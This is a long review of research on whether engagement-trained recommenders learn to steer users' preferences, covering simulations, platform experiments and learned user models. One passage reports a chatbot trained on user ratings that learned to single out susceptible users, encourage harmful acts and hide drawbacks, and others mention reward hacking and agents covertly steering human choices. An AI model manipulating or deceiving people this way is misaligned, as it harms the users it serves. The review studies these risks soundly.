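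Steering with ten right-wing items produces more total clicks than the simple plan only from the 19th recommendation onward. After 18 recommendations, the steering plan has produced 7 clicks on average and the simple plan 7.2. After 19, the averages are 7.75 and 7.6. Even over all 30 recommendations, steering is the better plan only if the discount factor is above about 0.94 per recommendation. The music recommender from VK discounts by 0.9 per track, so it would gain nothing from a plan like this.

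The example slightly overstates the increase. Under the actual rule, the average factor is 1.055, so ten right-wing items raise the chance to 0.4 × 1.055¹⁰, or about 0.68. The next table uses this average factor every time.

| Right-wing items shown first | Chance of a left-wing click afterwards | Expected clicks in 30 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 14.7 |
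| 11 | 0.72 | 14.8 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 12.8 |

Showing the first right-wing item loses 0.3 of a click but adds 0.022 to the expected clicks from each later left-wing item, so it takes 14 of those items to make up the loss. This fits the learned policy, which stops polarising about halfway through.

But the recommender doesn't know at the start who the user is, and finding out removes much of the gain. Suppose it spends eight items on profiling, half of them left-wing and half centrist, then shows seven right-wing items and 15 left-wing ones. That yields about 11.4 clicks. Going straight from profiling to left-wing items would yield 10.8, so steering adds only about 0.6 of a click per user.

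Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a simple rule that chooses at random for the first ten items and then sticks to the kind with the most clicks per showing. The rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because training produced a recommender that tampers with users even though a policy that didn't would have done about as well. One could also conclude that a company would lose little by using the simple rule.

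I would be wary of either conclusion, since the simple rule also polarises people. About three of its ten random items are right-wing, which raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items to about 0.48. If the rule then settles on left-wing items, it gets roughly 11.7 clicks in all, compared with 10 if the user's opinions had stayed fixed. A better comparison would be to train the same Q-learner on users whose opinions never change. Any right-wing items it still showed to left-wing users would be exploration rather than steering.

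### What the agent knows about its users

The agent records only six numbers about each person: how many left-wing, centrist and right-wing items it has shown them, and how many of each they have clicked. For each of the nearly two million possible combinations of these counts, training estimates the value of showing each kind of item. The counts leave out the order of events, so a click on a left-wing item produces the same record whether it came before or after the right-wing items.

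If a user has clicked on several left-wing items early on, the estimate for a right-wing item is high because, in earlier episodes, many clicks eventually followed. The estimates don't represent opinions, or the fact that opposing articles make people more partisan. The agent would learn the same estimates if right-wing items led to those clicks by making left-wing users bored or angry. It also couldn't explain why the strategy works or apply it to anything other than the three kinds of item.

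This is still enough to steer someone, because the estimates capture how each choice affects later clicks. But the agent just looks up three stored values and usually picks the highest, without planning. The three phases result from 30 such choices.

The task was also unusually easy to learn, because there were only three actions and the effect always worked in the same direction and never faded. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead assumes that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. In the simplified example, if the user's extra interest in left-wing items shrinks by 10% with each recommendation after the polarising phase, the steering plan yields 12.07 clicks instead of 16, barely more than the 12 from showing left-wing items throughout.

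### A click-maximiser that gained little from steering

The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) tested similar ideas with a deep neural network and more complicated simulated users. Each user has a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), which shifts toward content close to it and away from content far from it. Users who see too little that they like may leave. The recommender chooses among seven kinds of content, from far left to far right, based on its last 100 recommendations and the user's clicks.

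Sparr trained three versions. He rewarded the first for every click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and the third only for clicks on content near the centre. He tested all three on 1,000 simulated users, along with random recommendations and a hand-written rule that samples a user's tastes and then shows their favourite kind of content.

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
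|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for every click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for extreme clicks | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for moderate clicks | 51% | 23% |

The version rewarded for extreme clicks pushed most users to beliefs near −0.8 or 0.8, typically by showing mildly partisan content first and extreme content later. The version rewarded for moderate clicks pulled beliefs towards the centre. The ordinary click-maximiser shifted beliefs only a little on average, although it clustered users' beliefs around two peaks and left no users on the far right.

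The reason is probably how the simulated users click. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarised users click more, so the recommender can gain clicks by polarising people. In Sparr's, users click according to the distance between their belief and the content. A far-left user shown far-left content clicks about as often as a centrist shown centrist content, so moving people brings hardly any extra clicks. The two results don't conflict, because whether a click-maximiser steers its users depends on whether some opinions make people click more, and each simulation makes a different assumption about this.

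The hand-written rule, which did not learn from later rewards, also gathered users into seven narrow bands of belief. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) likewise warns that even myopic recommenders can shift preferences in undesirable ways.

### Newer simulations

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of harm without planning. Its baseline recommender is a bandit that gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. Unlike the recommender, the simulated users do some planning, which they combine with habits, and long sessions can have bad after-effects for them. In runs of 100,000 steps, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their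 long-term good, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform.

Other researchers have replaced hand-written users with language models that read and write posts. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) surveys several studies that compare recommendation algorithms on such users. These studies can show which of the researchers' chosen algorithms polarise a simulated network, but not whether a recommender would learn to do so by itself.

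Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest larger-scale successor to the early experiments, using chatbots, which write their own messages instead of choosing from a catalogue. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. They let it talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' positive and negative ratings, and repeated this several times.

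In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Some gave high ratings if the chatbot encouraged them, and others preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while it behaved well with everyone else. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints. Unlike an agent with six click counts, a language model can already respond to a description of somebody's character when this training starts, so training on feedback only has to connect that ability to the reward.

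Another setting comes closer to user tampering. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It was influencing what users did to get better ratings later, though only one exchange later. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

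They also trained over as many as ten exchanges, but this produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

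## Whether recommendations change real users

Simulated readers become more partisan because researchers write a rule that makes them. Real people may be harder to influence, and steering them can increase engagement only if recommendations change what they later want or do. Studies of real users measure three different outcomes: what a platform shows people, how long they stay, and what they come to believe or prefer. A new ranking can greatly change the first two without changing the third.

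### What platforms show people

If a researcher follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up among extreme videos, the algorithm isn't necessarily to blame, because a real viewer with the same history might have found the same videos, or worse ones, without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this problem by comparing bots that started out identical. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom favoured far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

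The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the people who watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist's viewing. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

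This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 wasn't pulling viewers towards the extremes faster than they would have gone on their own. It doesn't cover the years before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also count the gap between a person's own path and the recommended one as the person's preference, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference. And because bots have no opinions to change, experiments on them can't show whether a recommender gradually changes its viewers.

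Twitter's ranking pushed people towards partisan material. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm's selections were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other political side. A shift of that size would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

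Some slants in a feed may have causes other than engagement. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used bots on TikTok and found a Republican skew that the videos' views, likes, comments and shares could not explain. However, those public totals are a rough substitute for what TikTok predicts about a single viewer.

### How long people stay

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, so the usual ranking keeps people on them longer.

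A much smaller experiment suggests that similarity between videos can lengthen a session. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) had 30 university students watch short videos for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The median watch time per session was 18 minutes when the suggestions beside a video came from the same category, and under 12 when they came from all five categories. The number of videos per session rose only from 23 to 25, so much of the difference came from students watching each video for longer. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use, because the sample was small and the students had agreed to a daily minimum.

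Recommending videos similar to the last one doesn't always keep people watching. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Some people got balanced sets, with two videos from each side, while others got slanted sets, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that opposed it.

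In one experiment, slanted sets of recommendations added 7.3 minutes to the sessions of political moderates who had started with a liberal video. In another, they shortened sessions by 4.9 minutes for moderates who had started with a conservative video. Both effects are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes.

### What people come to believe

These sessions hardly changed anyone's opinions. Liu and colleagues measured views on the issue on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations detectably shifted the views of only two groups, both in the third experiment, by 0.03 and 0.05. The survey could detect persuasion, because the choice of first video did shift some moderates' views. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and this made no difference to their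 views.

Twenty-three minutes is short compared with years of use. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that produced the chronological-feed experiment. They demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning, cutting their share of the feed from 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. In the chronological-feed experiment, Guess and colleagues also found no significant effect on polarisation or other key attitudes.

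One reason may be that political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so there was little to remove. Another is that both experiments took something away from people who had already been using Facebook, often for years. If the algorithm had already affected them, removing it might not undo the effect.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active X users in the summer of 2023 to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so some people switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. The table shows the change for each group, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their old feed.

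| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

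All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events.

The accounts that people follow help explain why turning the algorithm on and turning it off had different effects. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who had just switched it on began to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't change which accounts people follow, so they continue to see posts from those accounts.

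Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust only for traits they had measured, such as age and education. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

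Partisan hostility can change within a week, though, if researchers target it directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For seven days, it moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer in the first group and 2.5 degrees colder in the second. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, and the second group reported more, but these differences were no longer significant in a survey after the experiment.

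The longest of these experiments lasted six months, around the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five rankings designed to promote constructive posts, reliable news or posts that appeal to both parties. Together these rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

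Six months of treatment thus had no larger an effect than one week did. The comparison is imperfect because the rankings and measures differed, and because Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But it gives no evidence that small shifts in hostility add up to large ones over six months.

### What an experiment of weeks can rule out

The experiments make it unlikely that a slanted feed radicalises most of its users within days or weeks, but a steering policy could work more slowly. Suppose a feed moves people's opinions by 0.03 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift would be 0.09 standard deviations, which is too small for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out. After three years at the same rate, it would exceed one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 86th percentile.

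Nobody knows whether real effects add up like this or fade. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture effects that build up over years. But they found no evidence that people who had joined Facebook earlier responded differently.

The experiments also applied the same rule to everyone in a group, whereas a steering policy would choose different content for each person and adjust it to their reactions. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained polarised left-wing users by first showing them right-wing articles. The slanted sets that Liu and colleagues used would never use this tactic on someone who keeps choosing left-wing videos. Their recommendations also ignored each person's earlier YouTube history. The null result therefore counts against one particular rule, but it is much weaker evidence about what a recommender could achieve by learning which rule works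 on each person.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If Facebook's ranking moved 1% of its users by one standard deviation and left everyone else alone, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, about half of the smallest change in partisan hostility that Nyhan and colleagues could expect to detect. Yet 1% of the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States in late 2020 is 2.3 million people. The researchers looked for differences between 272 combinations of outcomes and subgroups, defined by traits such as ideology and digital literacy, and found none that were significant. But the people who are easiest to influence may not share any trait that a survey measures.

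The surveys were also mostly about politics. A recommender trained for watch time is not rewarded for influencing political views in particular. It could make one person keener on gambling videos and another keener on skincare, and a survey about parties and elections would not detect either change.

Platforms can also measure and profit from effects much smaller than academics can detect. Pinterest tested its revisit model on about 12 million users per group, roughly a thousand times as many as Nyhan and colleagues had. Because the smallest detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a test that large can detect effects about 30 times smaller, other things being equal. A recommender could therefore be rewarded for producing an effect too small for any survey to detect.

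The length of the experiments is less of a problem for systems whose time horizons are public. Kuaishou's retention system, for example, has a horizon of only about three weeks for someone who opens the app daily, so training would give it almost no reward for a change that took a year to raise engagement. Three months is long enough to observe the changes that training would reward such a system for causing, if they are big enough to detect.

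### Changes that reach everybody

A randomised experiment measures the difference between two groups. If a platform's algorithm affects both groups equally, that part of its effect cancels out.

Suppose politicians learn that insults do well under engagement ranking and post more of them. Everyone on the platform, including people with a chronological feed, sees more insults and becomes 5 degrees colder towards the other party. People with the algorithmic feed see the insults more often and become 1 degree colder still. An experiment comparing the two feeds would measure an effect of 1 degree, although the algorithm has caused a change of 6 degrees in people with the algorithmic feed and 5 in people with the chronological one. The insults might also reach people who have never used the platform, through television or their friends.

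Stray and colleagues plausibly expect that hostility would fall more if a platform changed the feed for all its users, because less hostile users would share less hostile posts, and journalists and politicians would adapt to what the ranking rewards. They say that their design cannot estimate this effect. Liu and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation, because it kept the supply of videos almost fixed.

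Experiments in which people leave a platform go a little further, since they remove both the algorithm and the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But those who left still lived among Facebook users, read the same newspapers as them and voted for the same politicians. To measure effects shared by users and non-users, researchers would have to compare whole communities or countries that had the algorithm with others that didn't, and these differ in many other ways.

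### Did any algorithm change people in order to gain engagement?

None of these studies shows that a platform's algorithm changed people's preferences because the change raised later engagement. To show that, a study would need evidence that recommendations changed what people wanted, that this change made them engage more, and that training favoured those recommendations because they increased engagement in this way.

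The experiment on X comes closest. Among people who switched the algorithm on, opinions shifted and engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. But the change in opinions needn't have caused the extra engagement. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so people may have stayed because the posts were more popular. A myopic ranker would also produce the conservative tilt if conservative posts got more immediate clicks, and Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects can depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

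Getting users to follow new accounts also seems likely to increase later engagement, since it fills their feeds with posts they have asked for. But users who follow new accounts may have discovered ones that suit their existing preferences, rather than changed their preferences.

Russell's argument assumes that polarised users click more, but the experiments that changed partisan feelings offer little support for this. When Piccardi and colleagues made people warmer or colder towards the other party, they found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In the six-month experiment, where hostility fell, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The new rankings changed the posts people saw as well as their feelings,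 so these differences don't isolate the effect of lower hostility on engagement.

Platforms and academics have each run half of the experiment needed to answer this question. YouTube's SlateQ test compared a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, but Ie and colleagues report nothing about what users came to like or believe. The academic experiments asked people about their opinions but didn't vary how far ahead the recommender was trained to optimise. A platform could combine the two by running each recommender on a separate group of users for a year and regularly surveying both groups about their interests and opinions. If only the long-horizon group changed, and its members then used the platform more, that would be the first direct evidence that a real recommender increases engagement by changing its users.

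## What recommenders learn about the people they serve

To steer a viewer profitably, a recommender needs some model of how a recommendation affects that viewer's later behaviour. Correlations and good next-click forecasts don't provide one. Most of what platforms publish about their recommenders concerns next-click forecasts. The clearest attempts to model how people change come from simulators that engineers deliberately built and from a set of laboratory games.

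### The user as a list of numbers

A modern recommender condenses a person's history into one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until they help predict what the person will watch, like or skip, without anyone deciding what each number stands for.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail what goes into these vectors at Kuaishou. The recommender receives the user's ID, age and gender, their last 20 videos, and 256 videos that they responded to strongly. For each video, it also receives the author, the tags, how long the person watched, and whether they liked, commented on, shared or disliked it. Another part of the network takes in up to 100,000 older videos, which is well over a year of viewing for someone who watches 200 a day. It groups similar videos, uses one video to represent each group, and compresses the result into 128 vectors.

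Kuaishou's engineers compared this full set of inputs with a version that used only the ID numbers of the 256 videos. The full set raised the rate of likes by 12.8%, of comments by 9.9% and of new follows by 17.9%, as estimated by a ranking model rather than measured from real viewers. But *GEMs* (2026) reports a live test on the same app, with 5% of users in each group for seven days. A recommender that used longer histories beat one limited to the last 256 interactions on every key measure.

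Kuaishou supplies the age and gender in OneRec's vectors, though recommenders can infer both from behaviour alone. A vector might also capture that somebody is lonely, if lonely people watch differently, but good predictions don't establish that it does. Someone who plays breakup songs at two in the morning will probably play another, and a network can learn that from the songs and the hour without representing heartbreak.

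Researchers can look for a trait by training a very simple second model, called a probe, to predict it from the vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information, but the recommender may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter the part of the vector that carries the trait and see whether the recommendations change. The OneRec report does neither, and judges the system by its predictions and live results. This evidence places the system firmly at the level of predicting individual responses, but doesn't show how much those predictions depend on a model of human psychology.

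### Simulated customers

A recommender that learns by trial and error annoys many users before it performs well, so engineers have built simulated users for it to practise on. A simulator must predict how people would respond to recommendations that the old system never made, which is harder than predicting the next click from a log and is a step towards a causal model.

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) simulated shoppers searching for products on Taobao. One network generates customers, each with personal characteristics and a search request. A second network imitates how real customers behave. It chooses whether to buy, turn the page or leave, based on the customer's characteristics, how the search engine ranks products, and the page number. A third network classifies sessions as simulated or real, and training rewards the simulated shoppers when it classifies their sessions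 as real.

The simulator learned from about 400 million records. A million generated customers resembled real ones in their searches, their purchasing power and how often each group bought something. Shi and colleagues then trained a search engine in the simulator and tested it on the real site. People bought something on 10.1% of the pages it showed, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two engines that had learned directly from the records. Revenue rose by more than 2%.

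This was a success, but the simulated shoppers never change. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes each shopper as a vector of 88 numbers, criticises the simulation because the engine's actions have no effect on the user's next round of actions. A shopper keeps the same characteristics from page to page, and a new shopper arrives when that one leaves. The engine can therefore learn what makes a person buy this evening, but not what would make them a keener shopper by next month.

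Shi and colleagues also found that a powerful learning algorithm could do well on the simulated shoppers and badly on real ones, because it exploited the simulator's mistakes. They reduced the problem by penalising the engine for actions more extreme than most of those in the historical data. The penalty keeps the engine within the range of actions that the simulator's data covers. An unfamiliar way of influencing people would usually fall outside that range, so a company that trains its recommender on simulated users has a commercial reason to stop it from trying such methods.

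In *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues simulate a user whose interests change. The user's satisfaction with each item, r, depends on what the user has clicked before. They give the example of somebody who has no interest in Taylor Swift, happens to hear one of her songs, comes to like her others and eventually gets bored of them. The user picks an item with a probability proportional to e^r. If three articles have r values of 2, 1 and 0, the user picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

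The model predicted held-out clicks better than the alternatives on some of six datasets and worse on others. For music on Last.fm, its first choice was right 24% of the time, compared with 21% for the best alternative. On a set of shopping sessions, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 61% for the best alternative. The researchers then used simulated news readers to train a recommender that took later rewards into account. With five articles on a page, it got clicks at 77% of steps, compared with 71% for a recommender that used the same user model but chose articles based only on the next click.

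The readers in that test were also simulated. Chen and colleagues fitted them to data from 1,000 real people that had not been used to train the recommender. But the test used the same kind of model as the training did, so it would not reveal a mistake common to both. The model also represents a person only by their past clicks, so it can't distinguish a change in the person from a longer record of their clicks.

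*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, proposes the most elaborate simulated user, played by a language model. A prompt describes the person's age, location, viewing history and social connections. For each item, the model writes out some reasoning, picks an action such as watching for 20 seconds, and updates the person's "mindset". In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 plays a 30-year-old man who likes deep-sea fishing and UFC, a martial arts competition. He watches one UFC video for 30 seconds and likes it, then abandons the next after 15 seconds because he wants variety. Simulated users who are about to leave can tell the recommender what they would rather see.

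As designed, this is a causal model in the full sense. It specifies how each recommendation changes the person's state of mind, and the recommender is rewarded for making sessions longer and the gaps between them shorter. But RecoWorld is a blueprint, and Liu and colleagues report no experimental results. They plan to compare simulated sessions with those of human annotators and to test the simulator on existing datasets. Even a close match in session length would be weak evidence that the simulator has the mindset right, since a real viewer might also leave after 15 seconds because the phone rang.

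### Steering real people with a learned model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested a learned model of human choices on real people. They first trained a small neural network on records of ordinary play to predict people's choices in a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to influence that network. Finally, they had the agent play against new volunteers recruited online.

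In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a small reward. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

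In simulated games, the agent rewarded the target square generously at the start. Once a player had settled on the target, the agent assigned rewards to the other square, where the player would never see them, and rewarded the target only occasionally. If the player strayed, the agent rewarded the target more often for a while. It also learned to exploit players' tendency to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing. When that happened, it put a reward on the other square in the next round.

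These tactics depended on a model of people in particular. The agent trained on human data got the network that imitated humans to choose its target 76% of the time. An agent trained against a standard learning algorithm succeeded only 58% of the time with the same network.

Dezfouli and colleagues tried two more games:

- In a test of attention with 350 rounds, people had to press a key for most shapes and hold back for one shape in ten. The agent chose when the rare shape appeared, without seeing how the person was doing. It placed more of them towards the end, when people were likelier to slip. Mistakes rose from an average of 9.5 to 11.7.
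- In a trust game, people could invest money with the agent in each of ten rounds. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the agent decided how much to give back. An agent trained to maximise its own earnings repaid well at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second agent, trained for fairness, used the same model of people to make the two players' earnings more equal.

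The model behind all this was a tiny network. The researchers considered versions with 3 to 10 internal units, so any concept of trust or boredom had to fit in a few numbers. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, later used only four units. They kept the network small so that they could see how the steering works, using phase portraits, which map where a network's internal state moves from each starting point. From this they derive a method for detecting reward schedules that covertly steer people. This is interpretability work on a model of the user, and a similar method could in principle help to audit a recommender.

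The game differs from a feed in several ways. It lasted only minutes, the players had little at stake, the agent controlled every reward, and its influence didn't have to outlast the game. A feed's viewer can close the app, and steering that viewer's tastes helps a recommender only if the change persists. Still, platforms have everything the procedure requires. Pinterest's RecoMind already trains a recommender on a simulated viewer learned from logs, although that viewer's lasting interests stay fixed.

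### Histories as sentences

Since 2024, several large platforms have rebuilt parts of their recommenders to resemble language models. These generative recommenders learn to predict what comes next in a user's history, much as a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. The history might show that the user watched a cookery video to the end, skipped a football clip, and then liked a second cookery video.

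*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains how Meta's version, HSTU, handles both main stages of recommendation this way. It finds candidates by predicting the next item, then ranks them by predicting the response to each, as X's Grok-based ranker also does. According to Liu and colleagues at Meta, HSTU improved ranking measures by up to 65% over earlier models, and a version with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved results in live tests by 12.4%. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), also from Meta, reports that such models keep improving with longer histories, deeper networks and more computation.

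Kuaishou's OneRec predicts the next video as a code of three numbers, one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Another model computes each video's code from its caption, speech, cover image and a few frames, and from data on which videos appeal to the same people. The numbers run from coarse to fine, so the first might correspond roughly to cookery and the third to a kind of noodle dish. Each number has 8,192 possible values, which gives about 550 billion combinations.

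This training is limited because people can watch only what the old recommender showed them. A model that predicts their next video therefore learns which videos the old recommender tended to show, as well as what people like. *OneRec Technical Report* describes this as a ceiling, and Kuaishou adds reinforcement learning to get past it. For 1% of users, OneRec generates 512 videos, a second network scores each by that user's predicted engagement, and training makes OneRec more likely to generate the high-scoring ones. The score covers responses to the video itself, such as likes and long views, but not what the person will want afterwards.

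*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first version of the recommender raised watch time by 1.6%. The version in a later report handled about a quarter of the app's requests. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesign and warns about reward hacking, in which a recommender trained on another model's scores learns to exploit that model's errors. Viewers might not share the weaknesses it learns to exploit.

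YouTube's *PLUM* starts from a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 with about 4.2 billion parameters, roughly 900 million of which are active at a time. It learns to predict the codes of videos that people clicked, and a hand-written measure of each click's value determines how often that click appears in training. To test it, YouTube added its suggestions to the pool of candidate videos. The control group got the same number of extra suggestions from the best existing model.

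The most recent results come from *TransX Technical Report*, published in October 2026. Its main model raised clicks by 6.02% and purchases or other conversions by 4.45% over the sequence model already in use.

| System | Parameters | What it learns to predict | Gain in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU, 2024 | 1.5 trillion | Next item; response to an item | 12.4% on main measures |
| OneRec, June 2025 (*OneRec Technical Report*) | Four sizes, 15 million to 2.6 billion | Next video, then adjusted towards predicted engagement | Time in app: 0.54% (main app), 1.24% (lighter version) |
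| OneRec-V2, August 2025 (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*) | 1 billion in the comparison with V1 | Next video, then adjusted with real feedback too | Time in app: 0.467% and 0.741% |
| *PLUM*, October 2025 | 4.2 billion, 0.9 billion active | Next clicked video | Click rate: 0.76% (long videos), 4.96% (Shorts) |

The parameter counts don't measure depth of understanding. In an older design, almost all parameters sit in a large table with an entry for each item. The neural network holds only 0.4% of the parameters in the YouTube model that PLUM competed with, but 90% of those in PLUM. The gains also can't be compared with each other, because each is measured against a different baseline.

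Lê Nguyên Hoang's forecast that a recommender could become generally intelligent depends on recommendations continuing to improve as models grow. So far, they mostly have. OneRec's larger models predicted better than its smaller ones, and *PROMISE* (2026) found steady improvement with both model size and length of history. YouTube's largest PLUM model, with 3 billion active parameters, didn't beat the one with 900 million, but it was trained on far less data relative to its size.

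*TransX Technical Report*, which scaled different parts of the model separately, adds a reason for doubt. Deepening the part that processes a person's behaviour stopped helping much beyond a moderate depth if the rest of the model stayed the same. With more training data, the extra computation was better used in the part that compares the person with each candidate item. This looks more like the model getting better at matching than developing a deeper theory of the person, although the matching part could also store some knowledge of psychology.

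### Starting from a model that has read about people

Language models are trained on novels, advice columns, psychology textbooks and marketing manuals, which describe how people change over months and years. Click logs contain only faint evidence of these changes. A recommender built on a language model could therefore start with some information about how people become obsessed with a subject or come to distrust the news.

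YouTube's researchers trained four versions of PLUM to test whether that knowledge improves recommendations and how much the language model contributes. Two started from Gemini and two from random numbers. One version in each pair also had an intermediate stage of training, split evenly between watch histories and descriptions of videos, such as titles and transcripts. The table shows how often each version's ten guesses included the video the person watched next.

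| | Random start | Gemini start |
|---|---|---|
| Without the intermediate stage | 19% | 23% |
| With the intermediate stage | 27% | 28% |

Starting from Gemini adds four percentage points without the intermediate stage, but only one with it. So most of what Gemini brought to this task was also available from YouTube's own data. The rest need not reflect any insight into people. *PLUM* suggests that it could come from understanding language or from a general skill at processing sequences, and leaves the question to further research.

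But the experiment measures only what helps to predict the next video. Knowledge of how a lonely person becomes dependent on a streamer may barely improve that prediction, yet be very useful in a plan for the next six months. PLUM isn't trained to use such knowledge. A similar model trained on long-term retention might already have this knowledge and learn to use it, as the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback seem to have done.

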